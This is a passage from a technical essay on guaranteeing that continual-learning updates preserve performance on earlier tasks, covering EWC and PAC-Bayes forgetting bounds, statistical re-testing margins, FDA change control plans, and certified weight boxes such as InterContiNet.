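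Loss and accuracy are also different measures. When a classifier chooses the most probable class and gets it wrong, it has given the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. If the old model had an average loss of 0.10 and the operator could prove that the loss rose by no more than 0.023, the error rate would be at most 17.7%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in this way, the operator would need an average loss below 0.035.

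A large fall in accuracy can also accompany a small rise in loss. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 51% on a tenth of its inputs, and an update lowers this to 49%, the average loss rises by only 0.004, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

The limit on the surrogate also depends on data that the operator may not yet have. If the model gives the listed label a probability of 0.01%, as it might on mislabelled examples, the loss is 9.2 instead of 2.3 and the surrogate can be four times as large. The usual loss has no maximum, so no fixed λ limits the surrogate for every dataset. The operator can instead set λ after measuring $L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}})$, or stop training when the surrogate reaches a chosen value. Either rule limits the surrogate for all new data, but neither narrows the gap between the surrogate and the specification.

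### When the diagonal is good enough

EWC often works even without such a bound. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) studies why in models whose output is linear in the weights, trained with squared error. The old loss is then exactly quadratic, so there are no higher-order terms and the only remaining error comes from the diagonal approximation.

Heckel's penalties use the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output on each old example. For these models, $J^\top J$ is the exact curvature matrix. If the trainer stores all of it and sets λ to 1, training on the tasks in sequence gives the same model as training on all the data together. Even with this penalty, the old loss can rise, because joint training can also raise the loss on one task to lower it on another.

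EWC keeps only the diagonal of $J^\top J$, and Heckel proves that this can fail badly. In the proof, each task is to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin, and the direction between the clouds differs from task to task. For some choices of directions in three or more dimensions, EWC's error rate, averaged over the two tasks, is at least 1.5 times the lowest that a single classifier could achieve, whatever the value of λ. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more data would not help.

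Heckel also proves that EWC can be optimal even when its surrogate is poor. This happens when every feature separates the clouds by the same amount, in either direction, and the two tasks do not conflict overall. All the importances are then equal, so EWC becomes a uniform penalty that pulls the new weights towards the old ones. With the right λ, the resulting weight vector points midway between the two tasks' directions, which makes it the best single classifier for both.

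Heckel suggests that shuffled MNIST resembles this favourable case because most of its pixels are black or white. On ten shuffled versions, EWC did almost as well as training on all the data, and a carefully tuned uniform penalty came within about two points. On class-incremental split MNIST, EWC failed, as it did in the other studies. A good score on shuffled digits may therefore depend on the symmetry of the data, and is weak evidence that the surrogate follows the old loss.

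### Paying for a better surrogate

To remedy this, Heckel stores a sketch of the Jacobian $J$. The Jacobian has one row per old example, and multiplying it by a random matrix condenses those rows into $s$ random mixtures. The penalty then includes approximate interactions between weights. In a small model with random features that learned the digits two at a time, a sketch with 100 rows did almost as well as joint training.

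The sketch can take more memory than the training images. Heckel's network for shuffled MNIST had 397,510 weights, so a 100-row sketch holds about 40 million numbers per task, or about 159 MB at the usual four bytes per number. The 60,000 training images contain 47 million pixels at one byte each, or 47 MB. EWC needs about 3 MB in all. Storing the sketch instead of the images makes sense only if the operator must delete the images for some other reason.

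Heckel's guarantees also require larger sketches than the experiments used. For linear regression with $d$ independent features, the sketch must have on the order of $d$ rows, so it holds about $d^2$ numbers, at least as many as the exact curvature matrix.

For neural networks, Heckel bounds the average loss on the two tasks in the limit of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The bound includes a term for the sketching error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$ and grows as the examples become harder to distinguish from one another. Even for the most distinct examples possible, the constants in the theorem make this term at least

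$$28\sqrt{n/s}$$

where $n$ is the number of old examples. The loss in the theorem never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $s$ is more than about 800 times $n$. The complete Jacobian has just $n$ rows. The theorem does show that a larger sketch reduces the error, but it cannot certify a sketch of any practical size.

### The shape of the safe region

The weight settings that meet the old task's requirement form a region, and a safe update has to end inside it. With several old tasks, the update has to end where all their regions overlap. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* credits Knoblauch and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding this overlap is NP-hard when the regions can have any shape, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

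EWC avoids the search by using a simple shape, an ellipsoid around the old weights that contains the settings whose surrogate is at most some value ε. The ellipsoid is stretched along the unimportant weights. The inequality at the start of this section proves that training ends inside an ellipsoid of known size, but a certificate would also require proving that this ellipsoid lies inside the safe region. In the example with two interacting weights, the ellipsoid for ε = 1 contains the point (1, 1), where the old loss has risen by 1.9.

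NP-hardness does not rule out such a proof. It concerns the worst case over all shapes, and some shapes are easy to work with.

### Bounds for particular training methods

Theorists have also directly bounded forgetting under a penalty. According to Lanzillotta and colleagues, Yin and colleagues (2020) argue that many penalty methods minimise a local quadratic approximation of the earlier losses, and defend the approximation by citing studies of very large networks, whose losses appear to be bowl-shaped around a minimum. Lanzillotta and colleagues comment that researchers often do not check such assumptions in experiments.

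Kong and colleagues (2023) extended that analysis to an upper bound on forgetting. It depends on the number of training steps, the variance of the gradients and the smoothness of the loss. An operator knows the number of steps and can estimate the variance during training, but smoothness is harder. It means a limit β on the curvature in any direction, at every point that training might reach. Given such a limit, a standard inequality bounds the rise in the old loss:

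$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; g^\top\Delta + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Even very simple networks have no such limit on curvature. For the earlier network whose output is $a \times b$ and should be 1, the squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Its curvature with respect to $a$ is $b^2$, which grows without limit as $b$ does. The operator can get a finite β only by confining the weights to a region and proving a limit on the curvature throughout that region.

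A valid β may also give a very loose bound, because it applies the sharpest curvature to every direction. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' slower runs, the weights moved an average distance of 1.23. For a move of that size, with β = 10 and a gradient of zero, the bound on the rise in the old loss is 7.6, while the average measured rise was 0.30.

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2026) bounds forgetting for linear models that learn tasks in random order without a penalty. The tasks must be jointly realisable, meaning that one setting of the weights fits all of them perfectly. This excludes the two-weight examples above, where the old and new tasks require different weights. An operator who has deleted the old data cannot easily tell whether a new task meets this condition.

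### A bound for every algorithm

*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2026) removes most of these restrictions. Its data-dependent bounds cover any model and any training algorithm that keeps no old examples. The bounds are probabilistic and contain a task-disagreement term that involves the old task's unknown loss.

A standard inequality shows why a term of this kind appears. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over weight settings before the update and $Q$ the distribution after it. For any positive number τ,

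$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{old}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{new}}] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + \frac{1}{\tau}\ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[e^{\tau(L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}})}\Big]$$

The left side is the old task's expected loss after the update. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the distribution has moved, and the last term measures how much the two tasks differ in which weights are good for them.

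EWC's surrogate is a special case of the divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians centred on the old and new weights, and weight $i$ has variance $1/F_i$ in both, the KL divergence is exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\Delta_i^2$. EWC therefore controls the new loss and the divergence but not the disagreement.

An example with two weight settings shows how much this matters. Before the update, $P$ gives 99% probability to an old solution, which has a loss of 0 on the old task and 1 on the new one. It gives the other 1% to a new solution, which has a loss of 0 on the new task. Training moves all the probability to the new solution, so with τ = 10 the divergence term is $\ln(100)/10 \approx 0.46$.

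| Old-task loss of the new solution | New loss | Divergence term | Disagreement term | Bound on the old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everything forgotten) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0 (nothing forgotten) | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.00 |

The bound is nearly exact in both cases, but an operator without the old data can calculate only the new loss and the divergence, which are the same in both.

Friedman and Meir report that their bounds are tight and practical for several problems and algorithms. This is useful to researchers, who still have data from every task. But anyone who has old examples to estimate the disagreement can also measure the old loss more directly by running the updated model on them. Friedman and Meir also give oracle bounds for Gibbs posteriors, distributions in which a weight setting's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. These are less practical because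 oracle bounds depend on properties of the true data distributions that nobody observes.

Friedman and Meir's follow-up, *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, instead bounds the expected loss on each task just after the model learns it. This bound uses the training loss, the divergence from the previous distribution, and a term that depends on the numbers of tasks and examples, all of which are available during training. The paper's abstract reports informative bounds on several image problems. Staying close to the previous model can thus help to guarantee performance on the new task, for which the operator has data, but the follow-up does not bound the loss on earlier tasks.

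### Why a theorem is not yet a certificate

These theorems give guarantees only under their stated conditions. To use one as a certificate, an operator has to show that those conditions hold for their own system and then calculate a number below the threshold δ.

| Result | What it establishes | Main conditions | Can an operator check it without old data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate inequality | A limit on the penalty | The objective did not rise; the new loss is never negative | Yes, but it does not limit the old loss |
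| Heckel, full Jacobian | The same model as joint training | Output linear in the weights; squared error; λ = 1 | Yes, but joint training may itself breach the specification |
| Heckel, sketch | A limit on the average loss over two tasks | An infinitely wide network | No; one quantity compares old examples with new ones |
| Kong and colleagues | A limit on forgetting under a penalty | A smooth loss | Only with a separate proof of smoothness |
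| *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* | A limit on forgetting in linear models | One weight setting fits every task perfectly; random task order | Usually not |
| Friedman and Meir | A limit on forgetting for any algorithm | The algorithm keeps no old examples | No; the disagreement term depends on the old loss |

In one common design, an operator can calculate the old training loss exactly even after deleting the old images. Suppose the operator freezes an image network except for its final layer, which turns 512 features into ten scores, and measures the old loss by squared error. The old training loss is then a quadratic function of the final layer's weights. To calculate it later, the operator can store the sums of all products between pairs of features, the sums of products between features and correct scores, and the sum of the squared correct scores before deleting the images.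 These are 136,449 numbers, or about half a megabyte.

With these sums, the operator can compute the exact old training loss of any later version of the layer, however far its weights have moved. The operator can then reject an update that raises this loss too much, or train under a fixed limit on it. The calculation is exact because the loss is quadratic in the weights and the sums include every interaction between them. It measures squared error on the old training set, so the operator needs further evidence to show that the layer meets a specification about the error rate on future inputs.

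## Re-testing the updated model

The most direct way to check whether an updated model still meets its specification is to run it on fresh examples of the old task and count its mistakes. The operator can calculate the result's margin of error from the number of examples.

### From an observed error to a decision

Suppose the specification's score φ lies between 0 and 1, and the model averages $\hat\varphi$ on $N$ fresh examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the expected score. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

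$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi] \;\le\; \hat\varphi + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\beta)$ is about 3. The margin is then 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The operator accepts the update only if the observed error plus the margin is no higher than the threshold δ. If δ is 5%, a model tested on 1,000 examples must get no more than 1.1% of them wrong.

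That test is strict because Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every kind of score between 0 and 1. When each answer is either right or wrong, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, and an exact calculation allows more mistakes. The table gives the most mistakes a model can make and still pass at δ = 5% with 95% confidence.

| Fresh examples | Hoeffding margin | Mistakes allowed, Hoeffding | Mistakes allowed, binomial |
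|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 points | Cannot pass | 16 (3.2%) |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 11 (1.1%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 377 (3.8%) | 463 (4.6%) |

A model with a true error rate of 3% would almost never pass the Hoeffding test on 1,000 examples but would pass the binomial test about 94% of the time. A model can therefore fail a test even if it meets its specification.

Hoeffding's bound is still useful for graded scores, such as an expert's rating of each answer. If the scores run from $a$ to $b$, the margin is $b-a$ times as large. The usual training loss has no maximum, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest capping it at a fixed value. With a cap of 5, the margin on 1,000 examples is 0.19, and the guarantee covers only the capped loss.

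The 95% means that a model that breaches the specification has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, so a manufacturer that tests 100 such models should expect up to five to pass. It is not the probability that a model that passes meets the specification.

### Which examples count

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws from the population named in the specification. A thousand scans from 50 patients are not independent, because a model that errs on one scan of a patient is more likely to err on that patient's other scans. The operator can average the errors for each patient and treat each average as one score, but $N$ is then 50 and the margin is 17 points.

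Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the condition also rules out choosing test examples by a heuristic, such as picking those that look most informative. The operator cannot use examples that influenced training or the choice of λ either.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that test data represent the intended patients and generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also asks manufacturers how uncertain the reference answers are. If experts mislabel 1% of the examples, the measured error can be one percentage point too low.

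### Testing more than one model on the same data

An operator who tests 20 candidate models and releases the best has given luck 20 chances. If every candidate breached the specification, each had a 5% chance of passing and the results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. To correct for this, the operator divides β by the number of candidates, $k$, so the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{2N}}$$

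With 10,000 examples and 20 candidates, the margin rises only from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

This correction assumes that the operator fixed all 20 candidates before seeing any results. In a series of updates, the operator usually sees how one model did before training the next, and may gradually adapt the training to the test set. The correction then has to cover every model that any pattern of results could have led to. If the operator learns only whether each model passed, there are fewer than $2^{20}$ such models in a series of 20, but there are far more if the operator learns the exact number of mistakes.

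| 10,000 examples, 95% confidence | Margin |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.2 points |
| 20 models, all fixed in advance | 1.7 points |
| 20 models in series, with only a pass or fail revealed each time | 2.9 points |
| 20 models in series, with the number of mistakes revealed each time | 9.4 points |

These margins cover the worst case. The real distortion may be much smaller, but it can't be measured on the reused test set. Someone outside the training team can reduce it by holding the test set and reporting only whether each model passed. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from developers, and asks those who plan to reuse it how they will avoid learning too much about it. Using a fresh test set for each update avoids the problem, but 20 updates would need 200,000 examples.

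### Inputs that newly fail

Two models can have the same error rate and make different mistakes. If both are 95% accurate, up to 5% of inputs may be negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A hospital that processes 100,000 scans a year could have up to 5,000 negative flips with no change in average accuracy. The expected number would be 4,750 if the two models' mistakes were independent.

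Negative flips matter because people adapt to a model's weaknesses. A radiologist who has learned to double-check the model on one kind of scan may trust it on another kind, where the update has introduced new errors.

To count negative flips, the operator has to keep the old model, or at least its answers, and compare both versions on the same examples. The operator can write a separate specification for negative flips, with φ equal to 1 when the old model is right and the new one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For a limit of 1%, the binomial test requires at least 299 examples, and with exactly 299 the model passes only if there are no negative flips. A frozen path passes automatically if the system always selects it for old inputs.

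Comparing the two versions also lets the operator use inputs without labels. A negative flip can occur only where the two models give different answers, so

$$\text{new error rate} \;\le\; \text{old error rate} + \text{rate of disagreement}$$

Suppose the old model gets 2% of 10,000 labelled examples wrong. The operator then deletes those examples, trains the update, and finds that the old and new models disagree on 1% of 100,000 unlabelled inputs from the same population. If the operator allows each estimate a 2.5% chance of failure, the Hoeffding margins are 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points. With at least 95% confidence, the new model's error rate is therefore at most 4.8%, which meets a 5% limit without any labels collected after the update.

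The FDA's guidance includes the questions of whether a manufacturer will rerun stored patient data on the updated model and whether it will tell people about clinically meaningful differences.

### What regulators require before an update

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for a set of future updates before making them. The plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for training, testing and releasing each one, and the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer with an authorized plan does not have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

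Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues support their view that manufacturers must show such updates to be safe beforehand by citing the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles published jointly with Canadian and British regulators. But the regulators ask for less than a proof. They call for methods of validating each change and for ways to stop or reverse one that misses its performance criteria, which a manufacturer would not need if it had already proved every possible update safe.

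Under the 2024 text of the FDA guidance, the agency reviews the plan, including each type of change, before any update exists. The manufacturer later trains an update and tests it against the criteria in the plan. It compares the new version with both the original device and the previous version because small losses can add up. If each update could be one point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. If the update fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the update, unless an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. In that case the manufacturer may test again, though a second attempt on the same data gives a faulty model another chance to pass.

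One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. To release the new version, the manufacturer must show that false alarms have dropped significantly and that sensitivity is within a set margin of the original's. This planned validation tests only the finished model, not other models that the same training procedure might produce.

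The advance approval therefore covers the plan, and the evidence about each update comes later. A proof covering a whole region of weights could strengthen a plan, especially when software installs updates without human review. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them, but it does not require such a proof.

Many continual-learning updates would not qualify for a plan, because a plan's changes must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on more data from the same kind of patients may qualify. In the FDA's example, if the retrained software could also predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise that ability. Adding a new disease to a diagnostic model would probably require one too.

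The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan can face legal action. Regulators elsewhere are developing similar rules. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) in August 2026, recommends quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful acceptance criteria, and a mechanism to stop changes that fail them from taking effect.

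Expectations for medical devices that use generative AI are less settled. The FDA issued a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as a framework for dialogue that sets no current requirements. One of the paper's topics is whether manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may need to re-test its device after that company updates the model.

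### Where testing runs out

Testing again after every update soon becomes impractical for a device that keeps learning. Suppose the device tests itself on the same 10,000 stored examples after each of 1,000 updates, and each pass or fail affects what it learns next. The worst-case margin is then 18.7 points, which is too large to check a 5% limit. Bringing it back down to 1.2 points would take about 2.3 million examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also list the computation required and delay among the reasons full re-validation is often impractical.

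Random test sets also provide little evidence about rare inputs. If one input in a thousand is a night image, a random test set of 10,000 will contain about ten, and failing on all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. The operator can collect night images separately and give them their own specification. If that specification limits the error rate to 5%, 59 night images without a mistake are enough for the binomial test. Separate tests work only for rare cases that someone has thought of. To show that failures of any kind occur less than once in a million inputs, the operator would need about 3 million random examples without a failure.

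An operator that has deleted the old training data can still test the updated model if the old task keeps producing new inputs. A car manufacturer that has deleted its clear-weather recordings can make new ones on the next clear day. New inputs are harder to get when the data came from a partner whose contract has ended, or from patients with a disease so rare that a new sample would take years to collect. The model may still have to work for those patients. Without any inputs from the old task, the operator can rely only on protection put in place before the data were lost, such as a frozen path or a certificate that covers the new weights.

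## Certifying updates in advance by limiting the weights

While the operator still has examples of the old task, they can look for a locally invariant domain (LID), a region around the current weights in which every choice of weights meets the specification. If every later update keeps the weights inside that region, the specification holds whatever the new data are, and the operator no longer needs the old examples.

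The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. After each training step, the trainer projects the weights into the box by moving any weight that has passed a limit back to it. Unlike a weight penalty, the box is a hard constraint. Freezing a weight is the special case in which its two limits are equal.

### One score and two weights

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights (0.8, 0.5), adds the results, and must give the input (1, 2) a positive score. The current score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8. If each weight may move by up to 0.5, the first stays between 0.3 and 1.3 and the second between 0 and 1. Both inputs are positive, so the score is lowest when both weights are at their lower limits:

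$$0.3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 0.3$$

Every setting in the box therefore passes. If training on a new task produces the weights (−1, 0.2), the score is −0.6. Clamping changes the weights to (0.3, 0.2), which raises the score to 0.7. But the first weight then moves by only 0.5 instead of 1.8, so the model may learn the new task less well.

This box could be larger. If each weight may move by up to $r$, the lowest score is $1.8 - 3r$, which is positive for any $r$ below 0.6.

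A real specification covers many examples, so the operator calculates the worst score that any setting in the box could give on each one, then averages these scores. For an accuracy requirement, an example counts as correct only if every setting in the box produces the correct output. The share of such examples is the certified accuracy.

### How the bounds loosen in deeper networks

In a network with several layers, the operator can bound the worst case with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each layer combines the ranges of its weights and inputs to give a range for each output. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, every weight setting in the box classifies the example correctly.

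These bounds are sound, meaning that the true range always lies inside the calculated one. But the calculated range may be much too wide. Let $h$ be the score in the example above, which lies between 0.3 and 3.3 throughout the box, and add a second layer that gives class A a score of $h$ and class B a score of $0.5h$. The second layer's weights are fixed and A is the correct class. Because $h$ is positive, A always wins. Interval bounds treat the two scores separately, so they give A a score of at least 0.3 and B a score of at most 1.65, as if $h$ could be 0.3 and 3.3 at the same time. The method can certify this example only if

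$$1.8 - 3r > 0.5\,(1.8 + 3r)$$

which requires $r$ to be below 0.2, a third of the true limit. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would solve the problem here, but the same kind of error arises between hidden layers.

The arithmetic can add its own error. Suppose that the second layer instead has one output and a single weight of 1, which may also move by 0.5. The lowest possible output is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster formula that works with the centre and half-width of each range. It gives a lower bound of

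$$1 \times 1.8 - (1 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 1.5) = -1.35$$

so a positive output can no longer be certified. The formula's advantage is speed, since bounding a network with it costs at most about four times as much as running the network normally.

Averaging each example's worst case loosens the bound further, even with one layer, because different examples can fail at different weights. Suppose the score is $0.3 + wx$, with $w$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must be positive for both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The first example fails at $w = -0.5$ and the second at $w = 0.5$, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But any single value of $w$ in this range gets at least one example right, so the actual accuracy is never below 50%.

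Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that ranges in the early layers contribute most to this loosening. The early layers of a deep network may therefore end up almost frozen, with most of the remaining freedom to change in the last layers.

### InterContiNet: a box inside a box

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* introduces InterContiNet, which gives each new task a box inside the previous task's box. The method describes each weight by a centre $W$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and trains in two phases.

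In the first phase, it trains the centres on the new task with the ordinary loss. To keep each centre inside the old box, it sets

$$W = W_{\text{old}} + \tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$$

and trains μ instead of $W$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no value of μ can take the centre outside the box.

In the second phase, it holds the centres fixed and starts with the largest radii that fit in the old box. It then shrinks the radii by minimising the worst-case loss until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's accuracy on the task. If the old range for a weight is 0.3 to 1.3 and the new centre is 1.1, the new radius can be at most 0.2, so the new range is at most 0.9 to 1.3. Later tasks cannot use values below 0.9, even if those values were safe.

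In one of the paper's examples, the model has 95.3% accuracy after the first task and the chosen fraction is 95%. Accuracy on that task's training examples can then never fall below

$$0.95 \times 95.3\% \approx 90.5\%$$

however many tasks follow. The guarantee lasts because a maximum taken over a smaller region can only fall or stay the same. If $\Theta_k$ is the box after task $k$ and $\Theta_j$ is a later box inside it, then

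$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta_j} L_k(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta_k} L_k(\theta)$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on task $k$. Theorem 3.2 in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. The error does not affect the method, which relies on the correct version.

The table compares average accuracy after five tasks. Its last column gives the fraction of each task's training accuracy that InterContiNet was set to guarantee.

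| Test | EWC | Output matching | InterContiNet | Fraction guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 90% |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 80% |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 80% |
| Split CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 10% |
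| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 10% |

On MNIST, the guarantees are substantial, and accuracy is only slightly lower than with EWC. On CIFAR-10, they have almost no practical value, because a guarantee of ten percent of a task's accuracy is at most 10%, while guessing between two classes gives 50%. The CIFAR-10 network was AlexNet, an early image classifier that is small by current standards.

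A model with a loose certificate may still forget little. On a sequence of clothing images, InterContiNet kept accuracy on the first task above 90%, although the guaranteed fraction was only 5%. The certificate did not rule out a much larger drop after a later task.

The guarantee also covers only the training examples, as the paper acknowledges. InterContiNet uses running averages over recent batches to determine when to stop shrinking the box, so an operator who wants a proof for the training set should recalculate the certified accuracy on all of it at the end. InterContiNet also excludes batch normalization, because the box does not limit batch normalization's running statistics.

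Each new task also leaves less room for the next, and the box shrank faster when the guaranteed fraction was higher. With a guaranteed fraction of 5%, InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a sequence of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks.

### Searching for the largest region

InterContiNet looks for a box that meets the requirement, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one they can find. If one region contains another, the best weights for the new task in the larger region are at least as good as the best in the smaller one. Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so they restrict the search to simple shapes such as boxes.

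For a box $T$ and $N$ examples, the search works with the quantity

$$\text{size}(T) + \kappa\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_{\text{worst}}(T, x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Here $\varphi_{\text{worst}}$ is the interval bound on the worst score in the box, δ is the specification's threshold, and κ is the weight of the penalty for exceeding δ. The search alternates between adjusting the box to increase the whole expression and updating κ, which rises if the average worst score is above δ and falls otherwise. The two update rules printed in the paper move the box and κ in the opposite directions, so an operator who implements this should check the signs.

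Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. Small errors in the search can also leave the final box slightly too large. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore recalculate the bound with the true specification after the search. The certificate comes from this final check, so its validity does not depend on how well the search worked.

The largest box may be a poor one for learning. In one run, the box grew throughout the 1,000-step search, but the boxes that were best for the second task appeared early. Later steps mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output and narrowed the ranges of weights that affected it more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and later project each update into either the nearest box or the one with the lowest loss on the new task. This is safe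 if every saved box passes the final check. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves a similar rule for regions of inputs. Certificates for separate regions together cover their union, and a certificate for a region covers any part of it.

After each new task, the operator finds a box for that task and keeps only its overlap with the earlier boxes. If the ranges for one weight are 0.3 to 1.3 and 0.9 to 1.5, the overlap is 0.9 to 1.3. The overlap contains the current weights if they also meet the new task's requirement, but it may contain little else.

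More tasks can share a solution when their low-loss regions are wider. *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity* (2026) studies randomly chosen task solutions on a high-dimensional sphere, each surrounded by a low-loss region. It proves that all the regions almost certainly overlap if the number of tasks stays below a limit, which falls as the curvature of the sharpest task's loss increases. Certified boxes may stop overlapping usefully with far fewer tasks, since each box covers only part of its task's low-loss region.

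An operator who keeps some old examples can avoid the shrinkage. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested a version that calculates a new box around the latest weights when the model cannot learn the current task well enough. With its largest store of old examples, this version outperformed A-GEM, a replay method, on class-incremental split MNIST.

### Steering the search with importance estimates

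The importance estimates used in penalties can help decide which weights should have room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this with Fisher information and Synaptic Intelligence on class-incremental split MNIST. Fixing some weights tightens the bounds, which leaves more room for the others to change.

Without any steering, accuracy on the second task was 0.20. Fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised it to 0.39. The largest gain came from using a small sample of data from the second task to find the weights that mattered most to it, leaving those free, and fixing the other 82.5%. Accuracy then reached 0.73 with either importance measure. When 95% of the weights were fixed, accuracy fell to 0.07 or below.

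These are averages over 15 runs with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.25 at the best settings, so a single run could do much worse. The best result also requires the operator to know the next task before certifying the current one. A hospital that plans to add patients from a second clinic might already have data from those patients, but a device that learns from unpredictable surroundings would not have data from its next task.

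A bad importance estimate can only waste room for learning here, because the final check certifies the box without using the estimates.

A model that is very confident about its first classes may need large weight changes before it can predict any others, and the box may not allow them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore feed the model random noise during training and penalise confident answers to it. The model can then learn new classes with smaller weight changes.

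### Running time and the layers covered

For two tasks from split MNIST, their method took 43 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds for EWC, 16 for plain training and 70 for InterContiNet. The search for the box took 13 seconds, less than half of the 27 seconds added over plain training, although they attribute most of the extra time to it. The remaining steps, including projection, therefore also add substantial time. Storing a box takes two numbers per weight, the same as EWC.

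In the MNIST experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a complete but very small network, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then froze everything except a small classifier at the end, so the certificates cover only changes to that classifier. In the domain-incremental test, their method was more accurate than the others, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others reached.

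The language experiments are similar. Existing language models turned each text into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on top. They trained this layer to detect hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for it, and updated it on each of five other datasets. They also updated a classifier of English reviews on other languages. The certified minimums were high enough to be useful, and performance on the new data was often close to that of EWC. However, the hate-speech comparison used EWC with only one of the embedding models, so a better score with another model may be due to better embeddings.

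A linear layer on fixed features is a favourable case for certification because each class has its own weights. All the worst-case scores for one example can therefore occur together, and the bound is loose only because it averages over examples. The experiments show that an operator can certify updates to a classifier built on a large language model, but not changes inside the language model or in the text it generates.

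The exact results about weights in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* are also limited to frozen features and a few similar settings. In networks whose layers all trained together, the study recalculated the harmless directions at every step, and forgetting fell from 0.134 to 0.00003 as the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.003. Forgetting stayed near 0.5 when it calculated the directions once and stored them. Recalculating them requires old data throughout training, whereas a certified box does not.

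### Which examples may certify the region

A box that passes on a sample of old examples might still fail on the old task as a whole. Hoeffding's inequality can limit this risk if the operator fixes the box before looking at the certifying sample. Each example then has one worst-case score over the whole box, and these scores are independent draws between 0 and 1. With at least 95% confidence, their true average is at most the sample average plus a margin, which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. This bound applies to every weight setting in the box, because no setting can do worse on an example than that example's worst case.

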